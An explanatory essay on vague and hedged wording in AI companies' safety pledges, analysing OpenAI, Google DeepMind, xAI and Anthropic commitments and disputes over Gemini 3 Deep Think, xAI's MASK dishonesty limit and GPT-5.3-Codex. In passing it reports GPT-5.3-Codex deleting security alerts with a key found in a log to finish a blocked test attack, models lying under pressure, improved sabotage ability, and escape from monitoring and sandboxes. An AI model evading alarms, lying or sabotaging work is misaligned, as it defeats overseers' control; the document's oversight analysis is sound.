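# Vague wording in AI company announcements and whether it hides commitments

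## What a public commitment contains and how wording can weaken it

AI companies regularly publish statements about how they will build, test, secure and release their systems. Some of these statements are commitments. A commitment, or pledge, is a public statement that binds its maker to do or not do something in the future, and that others could check was kept. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company, so governments, customers and researchers rely heavily on what the companies promise.

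Many company statements sound like reassuring commitments but are so vague that no event would clearly show the company had broken its word. For example, a company may announce that it is strengthening its safeguards, or that it will release a powerful model only once the risks are low enough. Some of these statements contain a real commitment that is loosely worded, while others contain no commitment.

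Companies make pledges in blog posts, joint statements, open letters, safety frameworks (published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards) and system cards (safety reports published with new models). A system card is mostly a record of tests already run, and any pledge in it is incidental. Safety frameworks consist largely of pledges, and SB 53, a California transparency law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Open letters often ask other people to act, which does not by itself oblige the signers to do anything. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed a letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they called for "collective action" and urged organizations to use the short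 time left to prepare.

### Commitments, goals, forecasts and reports

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use words to do things, such as warn, apologise, appoint or promise, as well as to describe things. Philosophers call these speech acts. Austin called the family that includes promising "commissives", acts whose whole point is "to commit the speaker to a certain course of action". In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), John Searle rejected much of Austin's classification but kept this definition, and used an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to explain how commissives differ from assertions.

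Suppose a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If neither makes a mistake, their lists will be identical. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. But if the man took pork chops when his own list said bacon, changing the list wouldn't fix his mistake, because he has the wrong item in his cart. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's words have to match the world, whereas the shopper has to make the world match the words.

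Reports and forecasts are true or false, and a company that gets one wrong can publish a correction. A commitment requires the company to act. If it promises to finish something by June and does not, changing "June" to "December" on the web page does not keep the promise. Goals are harder to classify. A company that states a goal is saying what it wants or is aiming at, and it can miss the goal without breaking a promise. Searle removed "intend" and "favor" from Austin's list of commissive verbs, which are verbs that commit the speaker to doing something. Someone who says "I intend to" has expressed an intention, which is a different act from promising.

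OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains a goal, a forecast, a practice and a commitment within its first three pages. The goal is the opening line, on the company's mission. The forecast is that AI systems "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm", and the practice is running models through capability tests before deployment. The commitment is "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". The word "committed" appears in none of these statements. OpenAI uses it in the framework's second sentence, saying it is "committed to safely developing and deploying" its systems, where the only thing a reader could check is the adverb "safely". Searle warned against confusing the verb with the act, so searching a document for the word "commit" is a poor way to find its pledges.

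Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a sentence is a promise either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. "We test every model before release" is also ambiguous. It may describe what the company does today, in which case it only becomes outdated if the testing stops, or it may be a promise to keep testing. Readers have to use context to decide, helped by the entry's two conditions that a promise must concern the future and something under the promiser's control. An insincere promise is still a promise, so doubting a company's good faith is no reason to treat its pledge as void.

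Promises can also lapse. Someone who promises a friend lunch can later be released by that friend. A pledge to the public has no obvious person who can grant that release, so it matters a good deal whether the company has said in advance who may change the terms.

### Vague, ambiguous, underspecified

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) notes that in everyday speech "ambiguous" can describe almost any unclear wording. Philosophers and linguists distinguish several kinds.

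A word is vague when it has borderline cases because nothing fixes where it stops applying. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, counting settles whether Mary has 11 siblings but may not settle whether she has many, since "many" stands for no particular number. Under Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a statement is vague if there are possible situations that the speaker would not have known whether to count as allowed or excluded, even with more information about the facts. In its framework, OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A footnote gives "severe harm" a scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. "Sufficiently" has no such scale, so if safeguards stopped 95 of every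 100 attempts at misuse, no one could tell from the word alone whether that was enough.

Ambiguity is a matter of two or more distinct meanings, where the text does not show which one the writer had in mind. "Bat" is the stock example. It differs from vagueness in how a writer can clear it up. Someone who wrote an ambiguous sentence can simply announce which sense they meant. Someone who used a vague word cannot, because there was no hidden cut-off to reveal; they have to choose one now. So a company that explains an ambiguous pledge is reporting what it promised, and a company that sharpens a vague one is in part making a new promise. (Some authors, the Open Encyclopedia's among them, class vagueness as a kind of ambiguity whose meanings lie very close together. For pledges the difference in remedy is a good reason to keep the two apart.)

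An underspecified commitment is worded clearly enough but leaves out something needed to check it, such as a date, an amount or an actor. If a man with three sisters says he will visit one of them, his meaning is clear, but he hasn't said which one. The *Ambiguity* entry also gives the example of someone who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. He would be angry to get it raw at a restaurant but not at a butcher's shop. People usually fill such gaps from context without noticing, and a company and its readers may fill the same gap differently.

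A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a statement, such as "aim to", "may" or "where appropriate". OpenAI wrote that when it finds a capability with a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor it" under one of two headings. That sentence is true whether or not OpenAI monitors the capability.

The last term is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's, and it concerns the speaker more than the words. In *On Bullshit*, he took the essence of bullshit to be "indifference to how things really are", whereas a liar cares what the truth is and wants to hide it. His closest everyday example, which he calls by the milder word "humbug", is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divinely guided Founding Fathers. The orator wants his audience to think him a patriot and doesn't care what they believe about American history.

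### The eight parts of a pledge

A complete pledge specifies who will do what, to which systems, how much, by when, under what conditions, and with what evidence, as well as who may change the pledge. Few pledges include all eight elements, and a reader can score a pledge by counting how many it includes. This method works well on a recent example that is more specific than most.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5, 2026. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US government had just urged organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies wrote that the weaknesses do not affect those standards. Their own migration had been several years away, but they wrote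 that they "are aggressively bringing forward the migration of our own systems" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

| Part | What the companies stated | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether one company's delay counts against the other |
| Does what | Migrate to post-quantum cryptography | When a system counts as migrated |
| To which systems | "Our own systems" | Which ones are critical; whether suppliers' systems count |
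| How much | No figure | Whether some old systems may lag behind |
| By when | First half of 2027 | How much earlier the critical systems finish |
| Under what conditions | Nothing | Whether any event would excuse a delay |
| With what evidence | Nothing | How outsiders would learn that the work is complete |
| Who may change it | Nothing | Who could move the date, and whether they would announce it |

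The date is the most useful part of the pledge because from July 1, 2027 anyone can ask the two companies whether they have finished. Strictly, bringing a migration forward to a given half-year could mean only starting it then, but the remark that critical systems will finish "earlier" makes it much more likely that the date refers to completion. The word "aggressively" adds nothing to the pledge. The most damaging gap is the lack of evidence. Outsiders can check which encryption methods a public web server accepts, but they cannot inspect internal systems.

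It is also unclear whether the statement is a pledge. The companies used the present tense rather than "we will", so a defender could say in July 2027 that in December 2026 they really were bringing the migration forward. The headline *AI Giants Pledge Faster Shift to New Encryption Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) presented the statement as a promise, while *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) presented it as a change of plans. It seems more like a promise, because the date lies in the future, the work is largely under the companies' control, and they announced it while telling everybody else to take the same steps. Still, "we will finish by June 30, 2027" would have removed the doubt without making the announcement longer.

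In the same statement, the companies say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses, which describes a past action, and that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which describes a current practice. They also say they are "increasing safeguards" on their models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks. This wording refers to future action but gives no amount or date, so one extra filter would satisfy it.

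Three days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in a shorter text on the same subject, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The eight signers "strongly support" the government's guidance and "are working to support" others in following it. "Support" is close to "favor," which Searle refused to count as a commissive, and the signers set no deadline for their own systems or anyone else's. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote something firmer by the end of the week. The joint statement may be weaker because all eight companies had to agree on it.

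Mission phrases have the vaguest wording. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The actor is clear and "ensure" is a strong verb, but almost everything else is unspecified. "Benefits" has no amount or baseline, and the phrase sets no date. "All of humanity" could mean each person, so that leaving one person worse off would count as failure, or humankind as a whole, so that gains for some could outweigh large losses for others. Courts use the term "puffery" for promises so general that no reasonable person would rely on them as fact. Still, the phrase states a goal, so it would be unfair to call it a broken or evasive pledge. Readers and the company are mistaken only if they treat it as an assurance about a particular decision.

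### Evasion, carelessness and honest uncertainty

A pledge may lack a part for three main reasons. The writers may have left it out on purpose to keep the option of not following through, they may not have noticed it was missing, or they may not have known what to put there. A single sentence rarely shows which, since all three can produce the same words. But each reason leads to different expectations about the rest of the document and what the company will do next.

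If the writers meant to evade, vague wording should appear mostly where precise wording would restrict the company. The announcement should give exact figures for things already achieved and use loose wording for whatever might delay a product. The company would probably also avoid clarifying when asked, and later take advantage of the vagueness. Internal drafts, if revealed by a court or a leak, might be more exact than the published text.

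Careless wording should leave gaps throughout an announcement, including some that don't benefit the company. Terms would be inconsistent from page to page. The company could fix the problem quickly once someone pointed it out, and would have little reason not to.

If vague wording comes from honest uncertainty, the gaps should appear where nobody, inside the company or outside it, yet has the answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that vague words let a speaker stay truthful while unsure, and the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. A company that expects to finish some time next spring would mislead people by naming a day in March. An honest writer can also say what is still undecided. OpenAI admitted that it had not yet specified adequate safeguards for the most dangerous level of capability, which it calls Critical, and wrote that it would halt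 further development until it had. Readers therefore know that the standard is missing and what is supposed to happen in the meantime.

Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, falls somewhere between evasion and carelessness. The writer does not care whether the sentence is true, and is neither planning a particular way out of a commitment nor making a mistake. Polished wording does not rule it out, since Frankfurt observed that advertising and public relations employ people who work hard to get every word exactly right. In analysing humbug, he makes the more general point that an intention to deceive is a fact about the speaker's mind, and no property of the utterance alone can establish it.

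Companies can also withhold information openly. In the December 5 statement, the companies said they were not publishing their methods or the exact timeline of their discoveries, and they did not name the affected algorithms. Secrecy about an unrepaired weakness is easy to defend, but here it led to speculation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes how people online, not knowing which standards were affected or whether the flaws weakened or broke them, talked of banking security collapsing within days or weeks. Security might also explain why the companies did not list their critical systems, but not why they did not say how they would report that the migration was complete, since a one-line announcement in the summer of 2027 would not help an attacker. That omission could as easily have been hasty as deliberate.

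## Thresholds that are never defined

Most safety frameworks depend on thresholds, which they often describe only with an adjective or adverb, such as "sufficient", "meaningful", "material" or "significant".

Linguists call these words gradable because they describe qualities that come in degrees. A man of 180 centimetres is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player, so nobody can say whether "he is tall" is true without a comparison group. Whether something is "sufficient" depends on its purpose. Two litres of water are sufficient for a day's walk but not for a week's. Accountants call an error "material" when it is big enough to change a reasonable investor's decision, so the word's meaning depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. To interpret "a material increase in performance", the reader also has to know what the company measures and which earlier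 result it uses as a baseline.

If a safety framework doesn't define a threshold, whoever applies the framework has to define it. That is normally the company, which can choose the definition after seeing the test results.

A framework can also define only part of a threshold. OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. It defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and the baseline as the tools available in 2021, but it did not define "meaningful". It came much closer to a full definition for AI that improves itself. One of its two tests for the "Critical" level is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. "Several" is vague, but a reader could still tell a clear pass from a clear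 fail.

### Checking "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI pledged to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying a High model. "Minimize" means to make something as small as possible, but "sufficiently" loosens it to "reduce enough". In the same document, OpenAI also wrote "sufficiently reduce" and "sufficiently mitigated", apparently for the same standard, which suggests that nobody chose the verb very carefully.

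OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, first judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers how capable the model is, how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. So safeguards that were insufficient in March could become sufficient in June without any change to them, if a competitor released a dangerous model in between. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

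To check the promise, an outsider would need a list of ways the harm could happen, the measure and passing score for each safeguard, the results, and an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI's process should produce nearly all of this. Its staff are supposed to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard and write a Safeguards Report that assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI also promised to publish information about the safeguards on High models, though it reserved the right to redact or summarize it.

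OpenAI did not define how much remaining risk is acceptable, or list that threshold among the things a Safeguards Report should include. A reader could therefore have every test result and still not know whether OpenAI had kept its commitment.

OpenAI can fairly defend not giving a number, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a chatbot will contribute to thousands of deaths, and a made-up figure might be worse than none. It offered examples of evidence it might use, such as how much effort testers need to break a safeguard or how quickly staff fix a known weakness, and warned that many of these techniques still need research. That looks like honest uncertainty, but it is a weaker excuse for not publishing the passing scores, which OpenAI has to choose for each launch anyway and could announce before the results come in.

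### Hedged verbs, missing actors and nouns in place of actions

A gradable word leaves the amount open. Other habits of wording leave open whether anyone will act, or who.

Hedged verbs weaken some commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers what the company would do if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Even then, it says only that "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". It adds that the company "may also consider disclosing information" to other organizations, and nothing the company did could contradict that sentence. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) introduces its numerical limits as ones the company "may utilize".

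A company can also hedge a promise through its conditions, where the hedge is easier to miss. OpenAI's firm-sounding promise that it "will work with third parties" to test its safeguards applies only if OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants such testing and if high-quality testing is available. OpenAI decides whether the first condition is met, and probably the second.

Passive verbs allow a writer to leave out the actor. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the previous version, says that a model below the critical levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of severe risk", and that the safety case for a more capable model "will be reviewed before deployment". Neither clause identifies who will make the judgment. Using the active voice does not always help. In the 2026 version, external deployment must wait until "the appropriate governance function" finds the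 remaining risk acceptable, but that phrase does not identify who decides either. A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers cannot learn who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI's framework is better on this point because it identifies the final decision-maker.

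Turning verbs into nouns has a similar effect. Google wrote in both versions that an analysis of a model's risks "will inform the formulation and application of a response plan". "Formulation" and "application" need no subject, so Google didn't have to say who would write the plan and carry it out. With verbs, it would have had to name someone, such as the safety team, and readers would naturally have asked when the team would do it.

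These habits are weak evidence that a writer wants to be evasive. Lawyers, scientists and civil servants routinely write this way, often when they have nothing to hide. Readers do better to look for the missing actor or date elsewhere in the document, and to worry only if it isn't there.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

In February 2026 a threshold that Google had left undefined became the subject of a public argument. In its 2025 framework, Google promised a risk assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model, and a further assessment of any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It explained that such a change might undermine its reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable. Google said it would look for these changes with capability tests, including automated benchmarks, but it gave no score or size of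 increase that would count. It also wrote that the steps of an assessment need not be repeated where an earlier one is "still appropriate".

On February 12, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model uses much more computation per question. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar logic puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Deep Think is a slower and more expensive mode. A fairer comparison is with the November preview of Deep Think, which scored 45.1% at about 100 times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The update still beat the preview by almost 40 percentage points after three months.

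Google published test results with the release, but the text of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covers only capabilities such as mathematics, coding and physics, and contains no safety tests. This was awkward because Google had held back the full release of Deep Think in November for safety testing, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests, which had shown the model was safe to release. According to the blogger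 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement and then said that the framework did not technically require anything for this update, but that the company had run extra tests and would share them soon.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement calls the model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", referring to Deep Think's recent results. So Deep Think had apparently been running on a newer model than the spokesperson first said. Gallagher concludes that the public seems to have been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation.

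If that is right, it is unclear which promise applied. A new frontier model needed an assessment whatever its scores, while a new version needed one only if the change was material. Google's description fits either reading. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls 3.1 Pro "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series" and says it is based on Gemini 3 Pro, but also describes it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks.

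The model card also contained the promised safety results. Google ran a full evaluation under its framework, concentrating on Deep Think mode, and found that the model reached no critical capability level. The model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline on a set of machine-learning research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Its cyber capabilities also increased, though Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode on cybersecurity once Google accounted for its extra cost.

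Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that a model's abilities now depend on how much computation a user is willing to use on each question, so companies should measure risk with a large amount of computation from the start. With enough computation, he said, users could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, and if Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, Deep Think would have added little. Zvi replied that if outsiders could already match Google's method, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way in November, and if they could not, Deep Think needed its own tests. Neither knew yet that a newer model was involved. This weakens Brown's argument in this case, because the newer model, 3.1 Pro, scored 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think.

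In ordinary English, a score that nearly doubles is a material increase in performance. Solving logic puzzles is not dangerous in itself, but Google had written "performance" and had named benchmarks as the way to detect a change. It had promised to carry out an assessment, but not to publish it. If Google ran the extra tests before February 12 and they covered the usual risks, it did what the critics say it had promised, while denying that the promise applied. I would be more worried by the denial than by the week's delay, because it is hard to imagine what would trigger the clause if a rise of this size did not.

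Google's clause had one meaning but set no threshold, so Google could not settle the argument by explaining what it had meant. The argument over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in the same month was about a sentence that could be read in two ways.

In April 2026 Google rewrote the clause. A later version of a model now needs a full assessment only if it meets two conditions. It must have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google itself must believe that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. The second condition had previously been Google's reason for the rule. Google DeepMind also added a glossary, but it defines "material capability increases" partly as "material increases in model performance", which is circular. Its only example is a model reaching a critical level that the previous version had not reached.

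Other changes in the April text are improvements. Google now compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small changes can no longer go unassessed just because each one is small. It also added computation to the factors it tries to account for when testing, which partly addresses Brown's point.

Google could have gone further and set a numerical threshold, such as promising a new assessment whenever a version gains ten percentage points on any of five named benchmarks. Deep Think would have easily met that threshold. The rule would need updating, since a model that already scores 95% cannot gain ten points, but it could be crude because a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary assessment. A wrong figure for acceptable risk could lead to the release of a dangerous model, so honest uncertainty is a better excuse for OpenAI's "sufficiently" than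 for Google's "material".

### When a company does give a number

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists a lack of quantitative thresholds among the weaknesses of the leading companies' frameworks. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has supplied such a threshold.

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), published that February, gave the limit for a test of practical virology skills as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and the company said it intended to set the thresholds in a future version. The August framework included a numerical condition for deploying a system, which AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK benchmark establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then pressures it to say something else. The dishonesty rate is the share of those pressured tests in which the model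 contradicts its own belief, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its everyday answers are lies.

About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI justified this by saying the threshold did not apply to a coding model. xAI's own wording, as quoted in the LessWrong copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, was less direct. The company wrote that it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". This explains why xAI accepted the result but does not claim that the limit excluded coding models, and the condition AI Lab Watch quotes has no such exception.

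The reason is also doubtful. Coding models often work as agents, taking many steps with little supervision, and Gallagher says the risk of losing control is arguably greater there. xAI's own *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says that the model's ability to use tools creates "additional risks of misuse beyond what is present in conversational settings". Misuse is a different danger from loss of control, but the statement still counts against the idea that a coding model deserves less caution.

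Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the release as a violation, which seems right given the wording of the limit. xAI's best remaining defence would be the phrase "may utilize" at the start of the framework, which would make every limit in it optional. Even so, the numerical limit made the problem easy to see, because anyone could compare 71.9 with 50, whereas critics of Deep Think had to argue about what "material" means.

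xAI's one-sentence limit also does not specify whether the model should reason before answering during the test, which affects the result for the next model, Grok 4 Fast. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service, gives the model a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons first and 63% when it does not, so it meets the limit only when it reasons. Microsoft adds that prompts encouraging honesty reduce the problem, so the score may also depend on the instructions the tester gives before the questions.

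Grok 4.1 Thinking followed at 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if it is a dishonesty rate like the others. Scores of 47% and 49% under a limit of 50% look suspicious. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A company can train a model until it barely passes, or choose the mode and instructions that produce a pass, without making it much more honest. Two scores are too few to show that xAI did either, and training a model to lie less is what a limit on lying should encourage.

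A precise threshold can also measure the wrong thing. xAI adopted the MASK limit to manage the risk of losing control of its models, but AI Lab Watch argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that lies under pressure in 49 of 100 tests would satisfy the limit. Reported results can also change. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, and five days later the company noted in it that it had corrected the MASK result and several others. For a model near the limit, such a correction could turn a pass into a fail after release.

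## One sentence with two readings: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Suppose a guide tells a group of walkers, "Bring a coat and an umbrella if it rains." Some will bring a coat in any weather and add an umbrella if it rains. Others will bring neither on a dry day. The two groups disagree only about whether "if it rains" applies to the coat as well as the umbrella. In linguistics, the scope of a word or phrase is the part of the sentence it applies to, and a sentence that leaves this open has a scope ambiguity.

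In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and said that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous about the scope of a condition. If the scope is narrow, OpenAI left out safeguards it had promised, but if it is wide, OpenAI may never have had to include them.

### A condition in one column and a requirement in the next

The main table of OpenAI's April 2025 framework has separate columns for capability thresholds, the harms that could follow, and the safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

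In the risk column of that row, OpenAI described two dangers. People could use the model to launch many more attacks, and the model itself could get past the monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that OpenAI uses to contain it, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. The passage about escaping containment begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

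The safeguards column lists four items. Three cover security controls, protection against misuse by outside users, and help with cyberdefence. The disputed item requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and internal deployment means use inside OpenAI.

So the autonomy condition is in the risk column, and the requirement is in the safeguards column. Depending on whether the condition carries over, OpenAI had committed itself to one of two rules:

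- The strict rule: if a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment.
- The lenient rule: if a model is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment.

The two rules differ less than they seem to. An appendix to the framework lists five claims that could show OpenAI had met the standard against misalignment, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. Even under the strict rule, then, OpenAI could deploy a model with few added safeguards if it could show that the model lacked autonomy.

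| Does a model that is High in cybersecurity have long-range autonomy? | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | OpenAI must have the safeguards | OpenAI must have the safeguards |
| No, and OpenAI can show it | OpenAI can meet the standard by showing it | The requirement does not apply |
| Nobody knows | OpenAI must have other safeguards | The framework gives no answer |

The largest practical difference is in the bottom row, and GPT-5.3-Codex belonged there.

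### What OpenAI knew about the model

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch that the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, since the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

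OpenAI also used the model widely inside the company. It described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, and its developers said the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's training. The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI's public defence did not depend on the deployment being small.

OpenAI also did not argue that it had met the standard. Its monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it checked a model's actions after the fact. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", though it took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to be misaligned.

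OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. In a note near the end of the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

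That defence works only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure reliably. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence yet that the model had the necessary autonomy, but it also wrote, "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

The results in the system card support both readings. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 80% of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. In one, it set off so many alarms that the test blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the attack. OpenAI thought the results as a whole suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model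 still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

On the other hand, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular uses to test whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it requires enough skill to cause a High-level harm without human direction, including by deceiving people where necessary. A reasonable person could have doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of that.

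But doubt is different from having shown that it was not. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models, though its rate of covert deception remained low. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument from lack of autonomy was of that type. (Apollo's sabotage tests were short and told the model to do damage, so they say little about whether it could have sabotaged real work unnoticed.)

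OpenAI had also had time to build a better test. Until April 2025, it counted autonomy among the dangers it tracked most closely. It then moved long-range autonomy to its Research Categories, a list of capabilities that need further study, and committed to "investing in the development of rigorous capability evaluations" for them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a 2025 commentary, objected to the move on the grounds that autonomy was already developing rapidly. Ten months after the move, OpenAI still lacked a robust test, although its defence of the release depended on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy.

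### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had questioned Google about Deep Think, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the group argued OpenAI had released a High cyber model without the misalignment safeguards. The group added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

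OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI based that conclusion on the proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews safeguards.

Several outside readers disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, investigated and reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, writing in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI appeared to have broken both its framework and the law.

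Zvi also made an argument that does not depend on the disputed wording. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, so by the same reasoning it should have assumed autonomy and applied the safeguards, even under the lenient rule. He pointed out that OpenAI had stressed the model's autonomy in its publicity. The model's score on TerminalBench, the proxy OpenAI had named, had risen from 64% to 77.3%.

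OpenAI has a partial answer to this. The framework has no general instruction to treat an unknown capability as present, and long-range autonomy is a Research Category, so it has no High threshold to apply the precaution to. OpenAI's position is therefore consistent with the lenient rule, but it isn't very reassuring, because the company was less cautious about the capability it could hardly measure than about the one it could measure fairly well.

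Zvi also found it awkward that critics could accuse OpenAI only because it had made a fairly demanding promise and then been open about not having the safeguards. A company with a less candid system card, or a framework with fewer commitments, would have been harder to accuse.

### Which rule the text supports

The best argument for OpenAI comes from the heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a specific risk, the misalignment safeguards presumably address the danger of a model escaping containment. OpenAI described that danger as arising in conjunction with long-range autonomy, so without the autonomy the safeguards would have nothing to prevent. It would then be natural to state the condition only in the risk column.

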